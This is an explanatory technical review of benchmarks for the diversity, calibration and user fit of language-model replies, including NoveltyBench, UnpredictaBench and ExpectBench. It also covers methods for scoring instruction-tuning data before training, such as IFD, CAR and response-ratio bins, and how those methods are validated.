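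Researchers also can't fully tell whether raters disagreed because of taste or carelessness, a problem they also face when GDPval's experts disagree. The 2,296 raters made about 14 judgments each, too few to learn what any one person likes. Because the test compares graders with the average rating, a grader that correctly predicted an even split over the second joke would get no credit. With 25 ratings per reply, researchers could instead test whether a grader predicts how opinions divide.

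### Counting useful alternatives

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts how many different answers a user could choose from, which similarity scores don't show. It treats two replies as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new character names doesn't count as a new answer.

The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of replies by this rule and trained a small classifier on 1,000 of them. Its accuracy on the remaining 100 is given as 79 percent in the main text but 71 percent in the appendix. The software compares each new reply with one reply from every existing group, then adds it to the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. The number of groups among k replies is called distinct_k.

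A second score takes account of quality:

utility_k = (1 − p) / (1 − p^k) × (n₁u₁ + p × n₂u₂ + p² × n₃u₃ + … + p^(k−1) × n_k u_k).

Here u is a reply's quality, scored from 1 to 10 by a reward model, and n is 1 if the reply is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The user's patience, p, is the chance that they will ask for another reply. The benchmark sets p at 0.8.

In one example, GPT-4o had to name a dappled-grey filly living in the mountains. Its first four answers were Silver Mist, Silvermist, Silvermist again and Luna Cascade. Suppose the first is rated 8 and the last 7. Then distinct₄ is 2, and utility₄ is 0.2/0.5904 × (8 + 0.512 × 7), or 3.9. Four different names rated 7 each would give a utility₄ of 7, while a perfect name repeated four times would give only 3.4. Eight of the researchers answered the same prompt with Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg.

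The full benchmark has 100 prompts written by the researchers and 1,000 from WildChat. These are some of the results for ten replies per prompt:

| Model | Different replies out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

The small Llama model gave the most varied replies, but many were poor. Larger models in a family usually gave less varied replies than smaller ones. The utility scores may be unreliable because they depend on a reward model whose scores had a correlation of only 0.39 with average human ratings when Jiang and colleagues tested it.

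Models can produce alternatives when their earlier answers stay in the conversation. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the 100 handwritten prompts by asking for a different answer each time, and three leading models gave about as many different answers as the eight researchers did. The researchers consider their own variety a low estimate for people in general, since they all work or study at one university. But people writing answers for their own diversity benchmark may try harder than usual to be original.

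### When the right proportions are known

A model that gives many different answers may still give them in the wrong proportions. For most requests nobody knows the right proportions, but for a dice roll or a shuffled list they can be calculated. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) uses 448 tasks of this kind. Some name a probability distribution, while others describe a situation, such as six components that each have a small chance of failing, and ask for one possible outcome.

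Each model answers every task 100 times, without seeing its earlier answers. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the answers with 10,000 correct random draws by finding the largest gap between the two running totals:

D = max over x of |share of the model's answers up to x − share of correct draws up to x|.

The score, KS@100, is the percentage of tasks on which the test finds no clear mismatch. The threshold is lenient (p = 0.0001) and, by the standard formula, allows a gap of up to about 0.22. If the task were to flip a fair coin, a model would pass with 70 heads out of 100 answers but fail with 75.

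Even so, the best model, Nemotron 3 Super, passed only 32.6 percent of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 15.2 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 4.7 percent, while a random number generator passed them all. When the test used only two answers per task, Claude passed 97.8 percent, so someone who reads only one or two replies would rarely notice the problem. Variety alone isn't enough to pass either, since Llama 3.2 1B gave the most varied replies on NoveltyBench but passed only 8.1 percent of the tasks.

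A model that can run code could call a random number generator when a task names the distribution. That wouldn't help a company that uses a model to simulate how its customers would answer a survey, because nobody can specify the distribution of answers in advance. A model that can't simulate dice rolls accurately is unlikely to simulate the customers accurately.

### What users ask for next

Most users see only one reply, so it matters whether that reply suits the person who asked. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced ExpectBench, which uses people's follow-up messages to infer what they wanted. For example, if someone asks for a three-day plan for Osaka and then writes that they can't walk far, a model would turn this into a criterion, such as keeping walking distances short. A judge would then score new replies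 to the first message from 1 to 5 on how well they meet that criterion.

The benchmark has 12,000 conversations in nine languages, half of them for testing, with an average of 2.9 expectations each. GPT-4o scored highest of six models, averaging 2.72. The other five were small open models. GPT-4o was also the judge, though its scores agreed fairly well with those of four people on a sample of 283 expectations (kappa of 0.63).

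The low scores come partly from how the researchers chose the expectations. A satisfied user has no reason to write back with a complaint, so the criteria mostly cover things the first reply lacked. Some people may also discover what they want only after reading that reply.

Li and colleagues then had the models predict the expectations from the first message alone. With ten guesses per conversation, the best model predicted only about 40 percent of them. They attribute this to the models' limited understanding of users, but they didn't test whether people could do better. Nobody could reliably guess that the traveller can't walk far. A model could ask, or offer plans for different kinds of traveller.

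### When one good answer is enough

One objection to measuring variety is that a user wants one good answer and will never see the other 49. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that NoveltyBench doesn't test how much variety users want.

The objection holds for questions of fact and for advice where a mistake could do harm. A patient who asks about a safe dose should get the same answer every time. It also holds for much everyday writing and explanation. Someone who asks how photosynthesis works needs one clear explanation, and the filly's owner may be happy with Silvermist.

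It is wrong about requests for something distinctive. A motto should set a business apart, so it is less useful if a competitor's chatbot has suggested the same one. Brainstorming also needs variety, but a user can get it by asking for ten ideas at once, and tests that compare separate replies don't measure the variety within one reply. The purpose of simulations is to get a spread of answers.

Recommendations are harder to classify. GPT-4o's example replies to a question about the best car to get in 2023 all suggested the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid, while the eight researchers named eight different cars. A model would score higher on NoveltyBench if it recommended a different decent car each time, but a random choice doesn't help a buyer with three children and a small budget. The recommendation should vary with the buyer's needs, so a better test would describe several buyers to the model and check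 whether its advice changes to suit them.

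## Judging the training data instead of the trained model

A developer whose model keeps suggesting the same slogan usually has to change its training data. Finding out which data helps is slow because each candidate dataset requires training and evaluating a separate model. *OpenDataArena* reports more than 600 training runs to compare about 120 datasets on three small base models. It takes less compute to score the instruction data directly and train only on the best of it. These scores are available before training starts, unlike the checks and rubrics that reward a model's own responses during training. *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists three hoped-for benefits: fewer mismatched instructions and responses, a better balance between common and rare examples, and faster training.

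### Scoring an instruction and its response

Several measures start from the loss, which shows how badly a model predicts a response. For a response y of N tokens to an instruction x,

loss(y | x) = −(1/N) × [log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(y_N | x, y₁, …, y_(N−1))].

Response perplexity is the same quantity on a different scale:

perplexity(y | x) = e^loss(y | x).

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Neither a low nor a high value is clearly good. "Thank you for contacting us" has a low perplexity because it is a stock phrase. A high perplexity can come from an unusually informative response or from a garbled one.

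Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, proposed instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which compares the loss with and without the instruction:

IFD = loss(y | x) / loss(y).

Suppose a customer complains that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid, and the response offers a new lid. Without the complaint, a model would assign the word "lid" a low probability. If including the complaint lowers the loss on the response from 2.0 to 1.5, the IFD is 1.5 / 2.0, or 0.75. A score above 1 means the instruction made the response harder to predict, so the two may not belong together, and Li and colleagues discard such pairs. They keep the highest-scoring pairs from the rest, reasoning that a model learns most from pairs where the instruction helps only a little.

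Some later work divides perplexities instead of losses. The kettle example then scores e^(1.5 − 2.0), or 0.61. Both ratios cross 1 where the two losses are equal, but they can rank examples differently. If another instruction lowers the loss from 0.8 to 0.4, that pair scores 0.50 by losses and 0.67 by perplexities, so it ranks below the kettle example by losses and above it by perplexities.

Developers can also average the scores that a reward model gives the responses, or simply count tokens.

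Li and colleagues used IFD to select about 5 percent of Alpaca's 52,002 training examples, then compared a model trained on that selection with one trained on all of them. Three people judged the models' answers to 100 prompts, and the model trained on the selection had 49 wins, 25 ties and 26 losses. With 10 percent of a second dataset, WizardLM, the result was 37 wins to 31 losses, which is too close to show a difference. On Alpaca, training on the selection raised the AlpacaEval score from 26.5 to 34.7 percent but lowered the MMLU score from 41.7 to 36.5.

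### Choosing a model to write the responses

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, tested whether such measures predict how well tuned models will rank. They had 19 models, ranging from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, respond to the same 100,000 instructions, then trained five small base models on each model's responses. They scored each tuned model by averaging its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and its win rate on Arena-Hard. They also tested GPT-4 as a twentieth response writer, separately and with other instructions.

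Larger models didn't always write better training data. For four of the five base models, training on responses from Gemma 2 9B gave better results than training on those from Gemma 2 27B. Llama 3.1 70B also beat the 405B version on four of the five, though by less than a point each time. In the Qwen2.5 family, however, the largest model's responses gave the best results for four of the five.

Xu and colleagues compare a mismatched teacher to a college textbook in a primary school. They therefore proposed a compatibility-adjusted reward (CAR), which lowers the reward score when the base model finds the responses hard to predict:

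CAR = (average reward) / (1 + β × average loss),

with β set to 3. They calculated each measure's rank correlation with the results of the tuned models. These are the averages over the five base models:

| Measure | Rank correlation with results |
|---|---|
| CAR | 0.89 |
| Reward score (best of three reward models) | 0.87 |
| IFD, calculated with the base model | 0.84 |
| IFD, calculated with GPT-2 | 0.76 |
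| Response length | 0.59 |
| Perplexity, calculated with the base model | 0.43 |
| Perplexity, calculated with GPT-2 | 0.11 |

The best reward model and IFD did nearly as well as CAR, although the researchers call the existing measures inadequate. The choice of reward model mattered much more than the adjustment for compatibility. The other two reward models had average correlations of 0.804 and 0.57, and calculating CAR with the better of them lowered its correlation slightly, to 0.798. The experiment also compared averages over whole datasets, so it doesn't show that these measures can pick out the best examples within one.

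### Low, middle and high bins

Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, tested individual examples more directly. They scored every example on four measures:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Length | prompt tokens + response tokens |
| Response ratio | response tokens / prompt tokens |
| Alignment | cosine similarity between embeddings of the prompt and the response |
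| Semantic density | average over response tokens of 1 / (1 + log(frequency + 1)) |

Semantic density is higher when a response uses rarer words. The researchers sorted the examples by each of the four measures and split them into low, middle and high bins with about the same number of tokens, so that training on each bin took about the same compute. They trained a separate model on each bin, using Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B as base models and 10 percent samples of Natural Instructions and FLAN as data. This took 48 runs, one for each combination of base model, dataset, measure and bin.

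Each model was checked 12 times during training, using two tests. One measured perplexity on held-out examples. In the other, Claude Sonnet 5 gave each of the model's answers to 100 held-out prompts a score from 1 to 10, without seeing the reference answers.

A high response ratio gave the clearest advantage in perplexity. High alignment also looked useful on Natural Instructions, but on FLAN the middle alignment bin did best. This seems to be because 48.7 percent of the examples with a high response ratio were in the high alignment bin on Natural Instructions, while on FLAN 49.2 percent of them were in the middle bin.

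To separate the two measures, the researchers removed the examples in the high bin of one, sorted the rest by the other and trained again, which took 24 more runs. With Qwen on FLAN, removing the examples with high response ratios ended the middle alignment bin's advantage. Removing the high-alignment examples barely changed the results for response ratio. Response ratio therefore remained informative, though alignment may still add some information of its own.

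The judge's scores support this only weakly. The high response-ratio bin ranked near the top in all four combinations of model and dataset, but the bins' confidence intervals overlapped heavily. The study also used one random seed and covered only early training.

A high response ratio may mean that answers make up more of an example's text, not that the example is better in any ordinary sense. In FLAN's high bin, the median prompt had 44 tokens and the median answer had 24.5, compared with 113.5 and 3 in the other two bins. By these medians, answers make up about 36 percent of the text in the high bin and 3 percent in the others. Since a model learns mainly from predicting the answers, the high bin gives it more than ten times as much to learn from per token.

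The response ratio also varies with the kind of task. One FLAN example with a high ratio asks for a positive Yelp review, and one with a low ratio supplies a review and asks for its sentiment. Choosing examples with high ratios from these datasets therefore partly means choosing writing tasks over classification. This suits a developer who wants an assistant that writes emails, but if every example already asks for an email, the same measure might only select the wordiest replies.

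### Measures that change direction

Results from other datasets suggest that no measure works in every domain. In *OpenDataArena*, average response length had a correlation of 0.81 with results in mathematics but −0.29 in coding, where concise solutions seem to be better training data. The value of a dataset also depends on the model. The rankings of general-purpose datasets on Qwen2.5 and the newer Qwen3 had a correlation of −0.32, perhaps because Qwen3 had already learned what those datasets contain. For mathematics datasets, the correlation was 0.90.

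Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DataPrep-Bench*, tested 18 measures in six fields. They scored between 8 and 14 datasets per field, trained three base models on each, and calculated how well the scores predicted the results. Superfiltering, which is related to IFD but takes less compute, did best in finance but was almost uninformative in mathematics and science. Some measures correlated positively with the results in some fields or models and negatively in others, so a developer who followed them would sometimes choose worse data. The finance results come from only eight datasets, so even a correlation of 0.7 is borderline evidence.

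The researchers' own measure compares a dataset's embeddings with those of a reference dataset from the same field. It was the only measure with an average correlation above 0.70 in mathematics, science and medicine together, but it was weak in finance and law. Someone also has to pick a reference dataset that represents what the model should learn, which is much like deciding what belongs in an evaluation set.

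### Why data scores still need an evaluation set

Researchers validate each measure by checking whether it predicts some other score. *A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2024) gives the general procedure as

π* = argmax over π of Q(π(X)),

where X is the full dataset, π is a method for selecting part of it, and Q is an evaluation metric chosen beforehand. A different Q may favour a different method.

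If Q is perplexity on held-out data, it has the same problem as reference answers, because a model scores well by assigning high probability to one particular reply. *EvoLM* (2025) found that lower validation perplexity didn't necessarily mean better generated answers after this kind of training. Scores from a reward model correlated better with accuracy, at about 0.62 to 0.84, but a reward model is itself an automatic judge.

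If Q is an LLM judge's preference, the data measure can inherit the judge's biases, such as a bias toward long answers. In a separate test by Xu and colleagues, a model trained on GPT-4's responses averaged 5.7 percent on the two benchmarks, while one trained on Qwen2.5-72B's responses averaged 16.2 percent. They suspect that GPT-4 did badly as a teacher because its responses were shorter and less preferred by the judges. If so, a teacher's success depended partly on writing at the length the judges preferred, and a reward model might predict that success well simply because it has the same preference.

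*Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) compared selection methods in more than 60 configurations, training LLaMA-7B on parts of four datasets. The choice of test mattered a great deal, because performance on AlpacaEval and IFEval was at best weakly related, and the relation became almost negative for larger selections. The size of the selection also mattered. On Dolly, a dataset written by employees of the software company Databricks, the IFD method looked best with 5,000 examples and worst with 10,000.

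One response is to define a dataset's value only for a particular task and metric, as *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training* (2026) does. The same dataset can then help with one task and harm another. This definition is reasonable, but a developer who wants good replies to complaints still has to choose prompts and a way to grade the answers. Tests with answer keys, which make up much of Liang and colleagues' evaluation, avoid relying on a judge's taste but reveal little about such replies.

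### The case for cheap screening

Defenders of data scoring can accept all this and still argue that a rough screen saves work. A developer with 19 possible response writers could use a reward model to pick four or five, then train and test only those. This works as long as the screen rarely discards the best one. Developers also still use IFD for the more modest goal of removing mismatched pairs. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), which selects training examples for the chip-design language Verilog, first tests whether the code works and then drops pairs with an IFD of 1 or more. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) applies the same cutoff and keeps the top tenth of what remains, about 1.75 million examples.

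The argument is convincing only if the screen is cheap and does better than chance. Diddee and Ippolito estimated that scoring Alpaca with the original IFD method cost $111, while training on the whole dataset cost $16. Scoring with a small model such as GPT-2 reduces the cost, and in Xu and colleagues' experiment it lowered IFD's correlation only from 0.84 to 0.76. Calculating response ratios costs almost nothing.

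Random selection is also a strong baseline. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) used several methods to select 10,000 examples from large, varied datasets, and none consistently beat random samples by more than one percentage point on average. Li and colleagues did beat random selection on Alpaca, so screening may help more when a dataset contains many poor examples.

A developer can check whether screening the training data helps by training one model on the selected data and another on a random sample. The two sets should contain the same number of response tokens. Otherwise, the model trained on the selected data may do better just because it had more text to learn from. People can then compare the two models' replies to real requests that neither saw in training. This check needs only two training runs, but its reliability depends on the requests used and the people's judgment.
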